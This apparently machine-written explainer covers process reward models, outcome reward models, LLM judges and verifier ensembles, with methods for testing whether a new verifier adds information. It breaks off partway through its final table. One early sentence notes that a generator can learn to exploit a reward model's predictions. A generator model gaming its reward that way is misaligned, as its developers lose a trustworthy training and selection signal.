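# Do process reward models add information to existing verifiers, and do verifier ensembles generalise?

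## What verifiers and reward models do

A verifier is a program or model that scores answers to a problem, so that a person or program can keep the good answers and discard the bad ones. In work on language models, the answers come from a generator, a model that writes out its solution step by step. Generators often make different mistakes on different attempts, so a common remedy is to sample many solutions to the same problem and use a verifier to pick one. Developers also use verifier scores as rewards when they train a generator further.

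There are several kinds of verifier. An answer check compares the final answer with a known correct one, or runs a test suite or a proof checker. An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained on solutions labelled right or wrong, and it gives each solution a single score. A process reward model (PRM) is trained on labels for each reasoning step, and it scores each step. An LLM judge is a general large language model prompted to assess a solution, without special training for the task. Developers often combine several verifiers into an ensemble. A PRM that performs well by itself may still add nothing to an ensemble, because its scores may repeat information that the other verifiers provide.

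### One problem and three solutions

Suppose a generator writes three solutions to this problem: "A shop raises the price of an 80-dollar lamp by 25 per cent and later cuts the new price by 20 per cent. What does the lamp cost now?"

- Candidate A: 25 per cent of 80 is 20, so the price rises to 100. Then 20 per cent of 100 is 20, so the price falls to 80.
- Candidate B: A rise of 25 per cent and a cut of 20 per cent make a rise of 5 per cent. Then 5 per cent of 80 is 4, so the lamp costs 84.
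- Candidate C: A rise followed by a cut brings a price back to where it began. So the lamp costs 80.

Candidate A is sound and candidate B is wrong. Candidate C reaches the right answer through a false rule: if the shop had cut the price by 25 per cent instead of 20, the lamp would cost 75 dollars. The table shows the output one might expect from each verifier, with invented scores between 0 and 1. The last row shows a majority vote, which counts final answers.

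| Verifier | A (sound) | B (wrong) | C (right by a faulty step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check against 80 | pass | fail | pass |
| ORM, one score | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| PRM, one score per step | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.12, 0.10 | 0.07, 0.15 |
| LLM judge, asked if the reasoning holds | yes | no | no |
| Majority vote | 80 wins, two to one | 84 loses | 80 wins, two to one |

The answer check tests the final answer exactly but does not check the steps before it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes programmatic checks, which establish that something holds, from PRMs, which only predict that it does, and adds that a generator can learn to exploit a prediction.

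The ORM's score for candidate C is the hardest to predict. If candidate C were in the ORM's training data, it would be labelled "correct", because the label depends only on the final answer. But over thousands of problems, the rule that a rise and a cut cancel out will mostly lead to wrong answers, so an ORM can learn to give lower scores to solutions that use it. The 0.60 in the table is a compromise between these two effects.

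An LLM judge's verdict depends on the question in the prompt. A judge asked about the final answer may well pass candidate C. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prompted reasoning models to check solutions step by step. They found that changing even a few words of the instruction could move the judge's F1 score, which balances accuracy on flawed solutions against accuracy on sound ones, by three to four points. Many of the judge's outputs also contained no usable verdict, because the model looped, ran out of tokens or began to solve the problem itself.

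### Choosing one solution from many

The set of solutions sampled for one problem is the candidate pool. In best-of-N selection, the generator writes N solutions $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to a problem $x$, and the system returns the one with the highest verifier score $v$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \; v(x, y_i)$$

Self-consistency needs no trained verifier at all. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling many solutions from one model and taking a majority vote over their final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$:

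$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

Voting relies on the idea that correct solutions reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. With 40 samples per problem, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. A program must be able to tell whether two final answers match, so the method suits numbers better than essays or proofs.

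Weighted voting joins the two. Each solution counts in the vote by its verifier score:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a] \cdot v(x, y_i)$$

If each candidate in the lamp problem is scored by the lower of its two PRM scores, best-of-3 returns candidate A, at 0.97. In the weighted vote, 80 gets 0.97 + 0.07 = 1.04 and 84 gets 0.10. If the generator is prone to candidate B's mistake and makes it in six solutions, the plain vote picks 84 by six to two, but the weighted vote still picks 80, by 1.04 to 0.60. With eleven copies of the mistake, the weighted vote also fails, by 1.10 to 1.04, while best-of-N still returns candidate A. However, a single wrong solution with a mistakenly high score is enough to make best-of-N fail.

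An oracle is an ideal selector that returns a correct candidate whenever the pool holds one, so no method that only selects can do better. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter maths model on seven benchmarks. On average, a majority vote answered 66.2 per cent of the problems correctly, and an oracle would have answered 74.7 per cent. A verifier or ensemble selecting from those pools could therefore have improved on voting by at most 8.5 percentage points. These figures are based only on final answers, so an oracle gets full credit for candidate C.

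### How developers train a process reward model

Trained verifiers for this kind of reasoning go back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K. The team sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained a model to predict the label. At test time, the verifier picked the one it rated highest from 100 new solutions to each problem. This improved performance about as much as making the generator thirty times larger. The team also noted that some solutions reach the right answer by bad reasoning and are still labelled correct.

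*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of label. Its ORM and PRM were nearly identical language models that output "correct" or "incorrect" after every step. The ORM's training label at each step recorded whether the full solution ended in the right answer, while the PRM's recorded whether the steps so far were correct. Human annotators made the PRM's labels by marking the first major mistake, defined as a step that stated something false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the solution. Steps before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

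Six months later OpenAI did the same on a far larger scale. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and released them as PRM800K. The labellers marked steps positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. To get more from each label, the team mostly gave labellers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in these. The resulting PRM was better at choosing among solutions than an ORM or a majority vote. Lightman and colleagues note that step labels add no information when a solution is correct, because the outcome label already implies that every step is right. When a solution is incorrect, both kinds of label reveal that it contains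 a mistake, but only step labels show where. Candidate C is an exception because its outcome label is misleading.

Human labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with rollouts, which are continuations that a model writes from a given point in a solution. They defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To estimate it, a second model completes the solution several times from that step, and a program compares each final answer $a_j$ with the known answer $a^*$. With $M$ continuations, the soft label is the share that succeed:

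$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. If three of eight continuations do, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. *Math-Shepherd* used eight continuations per step and labelled about 440,000 solutions this way without human annotators.

However, a rollout label does not measure whether the step itself is correct. The first step of candidate C, for example, is that a rise followed by a cut brings a price back to where it began. Nearly every continuation from there will end with the lamp costing 80, so the step will count as good under both the soft and the hard label, although a human annotator would mark it as false. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, argue that rollouts estimate the chance of future success, which is the job of a value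 model, whereas a PRM ought to judge the present step.

A third source of labels is a stronger model. Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label data for smaller ones, and the Alibaba team prompted a 72-billion-parameter model to assess each step. The Alibaba team then trained PRMs on all three kinds of label and tested them on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which the verifier must find the first wrong step. The average F1 score was 56.5 with human labels, 46.5 with labels from the stronger model and 40.1 with rollouts. The last two scores are easier to compare because both kinds of label covered the same 860,000 solutions, while the human labels covered a smaller, different set. In best-of-8 selection the order reversed, but the gaps were small (64.9, 65.3 and 65.9 per cent respectively). The team's remedy was to keep only the solutions on which rollouts and the stronger model placed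 the error at the same step. About 40 per cent of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the stronger model's labels.

Projects define a "good" step differently. The labelling rules in *VersaPRM* (2025) count a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort, whether or not it is true. Two PRMs can therefore give the same step different scores without either being wrong by its own standard.

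Whatever the source of the labels, the usual training objective is the same. For a solution with $K$ steps, labels $y_i$ and predicted scores $r_i$, training minimises the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[\, y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \,\right]$$

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the step is good and 2.30 if it is bad, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. With a single label for the whole solution, the formula becomes the standard loss for an ORM.

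### From step scores to one score

Ranking whole solutions with a PRM requires a rule for combining its step scores into one number, usually their minimum, product, mean or last score. The choice of rule can change which solution ranks first. Suppose a PRM scores the five steps of solution P at 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.90, and the three steps of solution Q at 0.95, 0.70 and 0.95. P ranks first by minimum or mean, but Q ranks first by product or last score.

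| Rule | P (five steps) | Q (three steps) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.85 | 0.70 | P |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.63 | Q |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.87 | P |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.95 | Q |

Solution Q has the one doubtful step but wins under the product because it is shorter, and each additional factor below 1 lowers a product. Lightman and colleagues used the product because it can be read as the probability that every step is correct, though they noted its slight bias against long solutions. The choice made little difference in their tests, where selecting by the product solved 78.2 per cent of problems and selecting by the minimum solved 77.6 per cent. The argument for the minimum is that a proof is only as strong as its weakest step. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the minimum for this reason, although the mean did slightly better in its own comparison.

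The best rule seems to depend on the labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that the last-step score did poorly for PRMs trained on human labels and much better for PRMs trained on rollout labels. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) also found the last step best for a PRM trained on soft rollout labels. This is plausible because a rollout label on the last step is close to a label on the final answer, so the last score already reflects the whole solution. The human labellers of PRM800K stopped at the first mistake, so their data includes few labelled steps that follow an error, and a PRM trained on it may give unreliable last-step scores to solutions that went wrong earlier. The gap between rules can be small. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which trains a PRM without step labels, the last step beat the product by 0.1 points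 with one generator and by 1.0 with another.

Changing the rule that combines step scores can change many selections while barely affecting accuracy. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) compared the product of step scores with their geometric mean, which corrects the product for length, using the same 32 solutions per problem and the same step scores from a Qwen PRM. On 500 GSM8K problems, the two rules selected different solutions 121 times, yet each got 447 problems right. On 500 MATH problems, they differed 216 times and got 372 and 369 right. In most of these disagreements, both selected solutions had the right final answer. Reporting only accuracy therefore hides most of the rule's effect on selection.

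### Verifiers that write before they score

The verifiers so far are mostly discriminative, meaning they read a solution and output a number. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning about the solution and then gives a verdict. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to write such a critique and then answer whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes", averaged over 32 separately sampled critiques.

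In one of the paper's examples, a man cancels a 60-dollar cable package and takes one streaming service for 10 dollars and two more at 10 dollars each, with 20 per cent off those two for buying them together. The solution being checked treats 10 dollars as the full price of the pair rather than the price of each, so it calculates a discounted price of 8 dollars instead of 16 and a saving of 42 dollars instead of 34. A discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier recomputed the price of the pair, found the mismatch and scored the solution 0.0015. The gap was smaller for a wrong solution to a harder algebra problem, which the discriminative verifier scored 0.827 and the generative verifier 0.438. These examples were chosen to illustrate the method, so they show how it can help but not how often it does.

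Outcome and process verifiers can each be generative or discriminative. The verifier in *Generative Verifiers* gives one verdict per solution. Khalifa and colleagues built a generative PRM, which writes a verdict on every step. They trained it on 1,000 critiques from a reasoning model, keeping only those whose step verdicts matched the human labels in PRM800K. An LLM judge is also generative but lacks this training. Writing a critique takes far more computation than reading off a score, but the user can make the verdict more reliable by sampling more critiques, which a discriminative verifier does not allow.

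### Different verifiers, the same text

An answer check uses the known answer, and a majority vote uses the other solutions in the pool. An ORM, a PRM and an LLM judge normally use only the problem and one candidate solution. A PRM therefore has the same evidence as an ORM, so anything it adds must come from how it processes the text, which depends on its labels, its training data, the size of the underlying model and any reasoning it writes.

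The information in PRM and ORM scores may overlap heavily. Uesato and colleagues started training their PRM from their ORM's parameters. They also found that the ORM's predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, the PRM beat the ORM even when the researchers used only the PRM's last score, in effect treating it as an ORM. They suggest that the step labels had mainly taught the model better internal representations, in which case an ORM with equally good representations might perform as well. It is therefore unclear how much one verifier's score adds for someone who already has the scores of two others that read the same text.

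## How to test whether a new verifier adds information

Information theory gives this question an exact form. Let $Y$ be 1 if a candidate solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let $S$ be the scores of the verifiers already in use and $T$ the score of the new one. The information that the new verifier adds is the conditional mutual information

$$I(Y; T \mid S) = H(Y \mid S) - H(Y \mid S, T)$$

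Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A candidate that is equally likely to be right or wrong carries 1 bit, and a candidate whose status is certain carries none. The first term is the average uncertainty left when the old scores are known, and the second is the average left when the new score is known too. The difference is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $Y$ and $T$ are independent given $S$. This means that among candidates with the same old scores, right and wrong solutions receive each new score in the same proportions.

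The result depends on what counts as correct. If $Y$ comes from an answer check, candidate C in the lamp problem counts as correct, and a PRM that gives it a low score is penalised. If people set $Y$ by judging the reasoning, the same low score counts in the PRM's favour. The result also depends on the mix of problems and the generator, so a PRM may add information about one model's solutions but not another's.

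### What a verifier can add to a text it only reads

A PRM computes its score from the problem and the solution. By the data processing inequality, nothing computed from a text can contain more information about $Y$ than the text does. If $S$ included the full text, $I(Y; T \mid S)$ would therefore be zero for every PRM, ORM and LLM judge.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, explain why this matters less than it seems to. An encrypted document and its plain version hold the same information about the document's topic, because mutual information ignores the work of decryption. Yet only the plain version is of any use to most readers. The paper therefore works with usable information, which counts only what a chosen family of functions $\mathcal{V}$ can extract. The family might be all logistic regressions, for example. The uncertainty about $Y$ after seeing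 some input $R$ becomes the lowest average log-loss that any function in the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R](Y)\right]$$

Under this definition, computation can create usable information. A PRM does this when it turns two pages of algebra into a number that a simple model can use. So although a PRM cannot add information to the text, it can add information to the scores that other verifiers extract from it.

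Hewitt and colleagues measured what the layers of a language model encode beyond the identity of each word. The usual method was to measure how well the layer and the word each predict a property, then subtract the word's score from the layer's. This underestimates what a layer adds when the layer lacks information that the word already supplies. They instead compared a classifier given both the word and the layer with one given only the word. For the second contextual layer of ELMo, an early language model, this raised the estimate of part-of-speech information from 0.16 to 0.20 bits. Verifiers can also be compared separately or in combination. If a PRM ranks below an ORM, the ORM is the better choice when there is room for only one, but the PRM may still be worth adding.

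### Two new verifiers, each right 70 per cent of the time

Suppose half of all candidates are correct. Verifier A, already in use, accepts or rejects each candidate and is right 80 per cent of the time, on correct and wrong candidates alike. A new verifier B is right 70 per cent of the time. Whether B adds anything depends on how its errors relate to A's.

A new verifier B adds information to an existing verifier A if their errors are independent, given whether the candidate is correct. A alone leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty about a candidate, and A and B together leave 0.645, so B adds about 0.077 bits.

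Now suppose that B never looks at the solution. It copies A's verdict and flips it at random one time in six. It is right when A is right and no flip occurs, or when A is wrong and a flip occurs:

$$0.8 \times \tfrac{5}{6} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = 0.70$$

This B has the same accuracy as the independent one and adds nothing, because its departures from A are pure noise.

Even the independent B can look useless in a test that measures only accept-or-reject accuracy. A candidate that A accepts has an 80 per cent chance of being correct. That chance rises to 90 per cent if B also accepts it and falls to 63 per cent if B rejects it. Because 63 per cent is still more than half, the most accurate rule is still to follow A every time, and accuracy stays at 80 per cent.

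Choosing between candidates is different. If A accepts both a correct candidate and a wrong one, a choice based on A alone is right half the time. The independent B accepts only the correct one with probability 0.49 and gives both the same verdict with probability 0.42. With ties broken at random, it picks the correct one 0.49 + 0.21 = 70 per cent of the time. The copying B still picks the correct one only 50 per cent of the time.

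*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a paper on verifying candidate actions, proves that a yes-or-no verifier improves on random choice if and only if its rate of accepting good options and its rate of rejecting bad ones add up to more than 1. Among the candidates that A accepts, the independent B has rates of 0.7 and 0.7, which add up to 1.4, so it improves on choosing at random. The copying B accepts five in six of the good candidates and rejects one in six of the bad ones, which adds up to 1, so it gives no improvement.

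Across all pairs of one correct and one wrong candidate, A gives the candidates different verdicts 68 per cent of the time and the same verdict the other 32 per cent. If B decides only when A's verdicts match, the share of correct choices rises from 80 to 86.4 per cent. An experimenter who measured only accept-or-reject accuracy would have missed this gain.

### Fitting correctness with and without the new score

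Real scores are continuous and nobody knows their joint distribution, so the practical method follows conditional probing. The experimenter collects candidates with known correctness and splits them by problem into a fitting set and a test set. On the fitting set, one model predicts correctness from the old scores, and a larger model predicts it from the old scores plus the new one. Logistic regression is the usual choice for both. The estimate of added information is the average improvement in log-loss over the $n$ test candidates:

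$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{\hat{p}_{\text{old+new}}(y_i)}{\hat{p}_{\text{old}}(y_i)}$$

Each $\hat{p}(y_i)$ is the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. The next table shows how to compute the sum for the candidates that A accepts, with the independent B as the new verifier. The calculation for the rejected candidates is symmetric.

| Candidate | B's verdict | Share | Probability of the truth, A alone | With B added | Gain in bits |
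|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | accept | 56% | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.18 |
| Correct | reject | 24% | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.34 |
| Wrong | accept | 6% | 0.20 | 0.10 | −1.05 |
| Wrong | reject | 14% | 0.20 | 0.37 | +0.88 |

B makes the prediction worse for 30 per cent of these candidates, but the weighted average is still a gain of 0.077 bits. The true average gain cannot be negative, but an estimate from real data can be when the larger model has fitted noise. A negative estimate means that the experiment found no usable gain.

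The family of models also matters. Zheng, Kalaev and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting RAG Retrievers*, faced the same problem with retrievers, the programs that fetch passages for a language model to read. A closed formula based on normal distributions systematically underestimated the information in the retrievers' scores because it missed nonlinear relations, so they instead fitted an ensemble of decision trees, which is more flexible.

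### Comparing candidates for the same problem

A new score can improve log-loss without helping to select among candidate solutions. Suppose the score depends only on how easy the problem is. It will predict correctness well across a benchmark, because solutions to easy problems are more often right. But it will give every candidate for the same problem the same score, so it cannot help choose among them.

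A verifier's acceptance is partly a sign that the problem was easy. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 verifier models and found that they accepted correct answers more often on easier problems, while their rate of rejecting wrong answers did not change consistently with difficulty.

The usual summary statistic hides the difference. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. When an experimenter pools candidates from many problems, most of these pairs consist of solutions to different problems. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) writes the pooled figure as a weighted average:

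$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the share of correct–wrong pairs that come from the same problem, and is usually tiny. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested how well measures of a model's certainty predict whether its answer is right, and 99.05 per cent of its pairs came from different problems. One measure, the logit gap, ranked 80.1 per cent of those pairs correctly, but only 58.3 per cent of pairs from the same problem. Its pooled AUC was 0.799. Because so few pairs came from the same problem, perfect ranking within every problem would have raised the pooled AUC only to about 0.803.

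*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares ways of predicting when AI agents will fail. A score based only on task difficulty, computed without any data from the agent's run, had a pooled AUC of 0.945 but a within-task AUC of 0.500, which is chance. Predictors that used data from the run had pooled AUCs of 0.732 to 0.752 and within-task AUCs of only 0.498 to 0.542.

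Conditional logistic regression removes difficulty from the comparison. It starts from a model in which each problem $g$ has its own intercept $\alpha_g$, which absorbs everything that the problem's candidates have in common:

$$\log \frac{P(Y_{gi}=1)}{P(Y_{gi}=0)} = \alpha_g + \beta S_{gi} + \gamma T_{gi}$$

The method then takes the number of correct candidates for each problem as given and asks only which ones they are. This makes the intercepts cancel. With one correct candidate $c$ and one wrong candidate $w$, the probability of identifying the right one is

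$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left[\beta(S_c - S_w) + \gamma(T_c - T_w)\right]\right)}$$

If the new score is the same for both candidates, $\gamma$ drops out and the score gets no credit. Problems whose candidates are all correct or all incorrect also drop out, as they should, because no selector could change the outcome.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) applied this method to coding agents. Within a single software issue, knowing which model had produced a run gave an AUC of 0.72, while predictors that read the run reached 0.60 to 0.61. Adding a predictor's score to the model's identity did not help identify failed runs in any configuration, so the predictors duplicated information that was already available. In one configuration, the AUC within issues changed by −0.011, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.024 to 0.002.

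*It's the Problem, Not the Path* describes a mistake that experimenters can make when controlling for difficulty by hand. A natural measure of difficulty for one attempt is the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. If 6 of 10 attempts succeed, each successful one has 5 successes among the other 9, and each failed one has 6. The measure therefore ranks every failed attempt above every successful one, and its AUC within problems is exactly 0. A model with this feature would seem to predict correctness within problems very well, but only because the feature reveals whether each attempt succeeded.

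Information about difficulty can still help a system decide whether to answer or which problems to sample more. A report on a new verifier should therefore give both the pooled gain and the within-problem gain, and use the within-problem gain to judge selection.

### From added information to better selections

Information gains do not translate into accuracy at a fixed rate. A new score may sharpen the estimates for candidates that were never going to win, or confirm choices that were already right. The next measurement is therefore direct: select with the old verifiers, select with the old and new ones together, and compare the share of problems solved. The room for improvement ends at the oracle, so the gain is easier to interpret as a share of the gap:

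$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{old+new}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{old}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{old}}}$$

For the pairs judged by A and the independent B, the oracle is always right, so the share of the gap closed is (86.4 − 80) / (100 − 80), or 32 per cent. In the Qwen team's pools of eight solutions, the oracle was 8.5 percentage points ahead of a majority vote, so one extra point would close about 12 per cent of the gap. A reader told only "plus one point" could not tell whether the possible gain was 8.5 points or 30.

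*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes a similar correction for probes of neural networks. It divides the gain from conditional probing by the distance between a floor, set by the information the observer already has, and a ceiling, set by what the full input determines about the target. The oracle is a stricter standard than this ceiling because it has access to the right answer, and some wrong solutions may contain no mistake that a verifier of practical size could find. A verifier that closes a third of the gap to the oracle may therefore already be close to the best performance possible from the text alone.

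When the gap is small, one or two problems can change the ratio a lot. The oracle's accuracy also rises with the number of candidates, so the same verifier can close a large share of the gap at 8 candidates and a small share at 256.

It helps to count both the wrong selections that a new verifier corrects and the correct ones it replaces with wrong ones. Suppose that on a 500-problem benchmark, adding a PRM corrects 60 selections and introduces 50 errors. Accuracy rises by 2 points, but the standard error of that difference is about $\sqrt{60+50}/500$, or 2.1 points, so the gain could easily be chance. The 110 changes still show that the PRM's scores differ substantially from those already in use, which is useful to know when the combined accuracy hardly changes.

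### Controls

Each selector must choose from the same candidate pool. If the new verifier gets fresh samples, its apparent gain includes the effect of random differences between the samples, and possibly of a better generator or prompt.

The comparison also needs equal compute. Scoring 64 solutions with a large PRM uses compute that could instead generate more samples for a majority vote or run the old LLM judge a second time. The second run is an especially useful baseline because averaging two runs of the same judge removes some noise without a new verifier. *VStress* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of allocating about 5,120 verifier calls. One call on each of 5,120 items gave a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on correct items and accuracy on wrong items) of 0.605, while five calls on each of 1,024 items gave 0.638. A policy that chose each next call by its estimated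 added information, and stopped when that estimate became low, reached 0.654 with 3.4 calls per item.

Hu and colleagues also estimated the added information for different pairs of verifiers: 0.013 for a repeat of the same model, 0.046 for a variant from the same family and 0.091 for a model from another family. The order is plausible, but the study is small and partly artificial, and its measures of dependence are inconsistent. For the cross-family pair, Hu and colleagues report disagreement on 43 per cent of items and a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.74. Kappa cannot exceed the raw rate of agreement, which here would be 57 per cent, so the two figures cannot describe the same verdicts.

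The old scores need to be recalibrated on the fitting problems before the comparison. Suppose an ORM's score has a curved relationship with the log-odds of correctness, but the baseline model fits only a straight line. Then even adding the square of the ORM's own score would improve the fit, although it adds no information. A PRM that roughly tracked that square would improve the fit for the same reason and wrongly appear to add information. A baseline that fits a flexible curve for each old score prevents this.

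The baseline should also include features that take little compute, such as answer frequency and length. Answer frequency, the share of the pool that reaches the same final answer, is the most important because a majority vote supplies it with no extra computation. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, the predictors that used an agent's whole run did not significantly beat a baseline of the run's length and the model's identity in any of ten pooled comparisons.

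Shuffling the new score shows how large a gain the procedure can produce when the score has no information about individual solutions. Randomly reassigning the PRM's scores among the candidates for each problem preserves their distribution and their link to difficulty, but removes any link to particular solutions. The within-problem gain should then vanish. If the pooled gain remains after the shuffle, it came from difficulty. This control cannot detect redundancy, because shuffling a noisy copy of the ORM would also remove its link to particular solutions. Detecting redundancy requires the comparison with the old scores.

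Candidates for the same problem resemble each other, so 500 problems with 64 candidates each provide much less information than 32,000 independent observations. All candidates for a problem must therefore be in the same set, either fitting or test. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) grouped 96,855 response pairs by the user's last message and placed each group entirely in the training or development data. Error bars must also account for this grouping. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) uses a bootstrap that draws whole problems with replacement 2,000 times, evaluates every method on the same draws, and computes the confidence interval from the spread of the differences between methods.

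### Why a test on the difference in AUC misleads

Comparing the AUC with and without the new score using the DeLong test, the standard significance test for two AUCs, may not show whether the score adds information. Medical statisticians have argued about this for over a decade, because adding a blood marker to a risk score raises the same question as adding a PRM to an ensemble. They were puzzled by repeated cases in which a new marker was clearly associated with the disease once the old predictors were in the model, yet the rise in AUC was not significant.

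In *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance* (2012), Pepe, Kerr and colleagues proved that both tests check the same hypothesis. The AUC of the best prediction rises if the new predictor changes anyone's true probability of the outcome, and otherwise stays the same. Consistent with this result, the independent B raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.864, even though it leaves accept-or-reject accuracy at 80 per cent.

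The two models are nested, meaning that the larger one contains every input of the smaller one. *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models* (Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino, 2012) showed that the DeLong test is unreliable for such models when researchers use the same data to fit and compare them. If the new predictor is useless, its fitted weight is close to zero and the two models make almost the same predictions. The difference in AUC then does not follow the normal distribution that the test assumes, and the test finds significant results far too rarely.

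The loss is large. Pepe and colleagues simulated datasets with 100 cases and 900 controls and tested at the 5 per cent level. The DeLong test gave a false positive in 0.2 per cent of datasets when the new predictor was useless, and detected the improvement in 28 per cent when the predictor was modest but real. The Wald test, which divides the new predictor's weight by its standard error, gave false positives in 5.1 per cent and detected the real predictor in 91 per cent. In data on 284 patients with suspected narrowing of a kidney artery, a deliberately noisy version of a blood marker gave $p = 0.009$ by the Wald test and $p = 0.12$ by the DeLong test. A developer who relied on the DeLong test alone could therefore discard a useful PRM.

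Demler and colleagues recommend testing the association first and, if it is significant, estimating the change in AUC with a confidence interval. Vickers and colleagues, in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, add that requiring both the association and the change in AUC to be significant is illogical and lowers the chance of finding a real improvement.

Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, argued that this criticism had unfairly damaged the AUC's reputation. The DeLong test compares two fixed models on data not used to fit them, and in that setting its false-positive rate in their simulations was 5.0 to 5.4 per cent. With 90 patients and 16 predictors, the alternatives gave more false positives. The likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the two models fit, flagged a useless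 predictor 10 per cent of the time, and the Wald test 8 per cent. A test on the weight checks whether the new score holds any information at all, while a comparison of fixed models checks whether this particular fitted ensemble beats its predecessor.

Cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, causes the opposite error. It can make the DeLong test far too lenient instead of far too strict, because the training sets overlap and the results from different parts are therefore not independent. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, compared models with equal expected performance and found that the test gave false positives in 21 per cent of cases after one round of tenfold cross-validation and in 77 per cent after thirty rounds.

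For verifiers, either method works if it accounts for candidates being grouped by problem. One is to test the new score's weight in the conditional logistic regression, which already treats each problem as a unit. The other is to freeze both models, apply them to new problems and bootstrap the difference between them by resampling whole problems. An unmodified DeLong test is unsuitable even on new problems, because it treats candidates as independent.

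No finite experiment can prove that a verifier adds exactly nothing. A test has to distinguish zero conditional information from at least some threshold $\varepsilon$, and *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* (Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel, 2025) studies how many samples this takes. A developer therefore needs to decide in advance what gain would make the PRM worth running. If the whole confidence interval lies below that gain, the developer can drop the PRM. If the interval includes both zero and a worthwhile gain, the experiment was too small to settle the question.

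### Accuracy, redundancy and error correlation

Measuring the added information does not explain it. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, split the contribution of a new ensemble member into parts. Let $X_j$ be the new member's verdict, $X_S$ the verdicts of the existing members, and $E_j$ and $E_S$ the records of whether each of them was wrong. If errors are equally likely on correct and wrong candidates, then

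$$I(Y; X_j \mid X_S) = \underbrace{I(Y; X_j)}_{\text{accuracy}} - \underbrace{I(X_j; X_S)}_{\text{redundancy}} + \underbrace{I(E_j; E_S)}_{\text{error correlation}}$$

If the errors depend on the label, the sum also includes a correction term. The error correlation has a plus sign, which is surprising because shared errors are the usual reason ensembles perform worse than expected. But two verifiers that make the same errors also give the same verdicts, which increases the redundancy term, so the net effect of shared errors can be positive or negative. The table applies the formula to A and three versions of B that are each right 70 per cent of the time. The third version repeats every error that A makes and adds some of its own.

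| Verifier B | Accuracy | Redundancy | Error correlation | Added information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs independently of A | 0.119 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.077 |
| Copies A, flipping one verdict in six | 0.119 | 0.350 | 0.231 | 0 |
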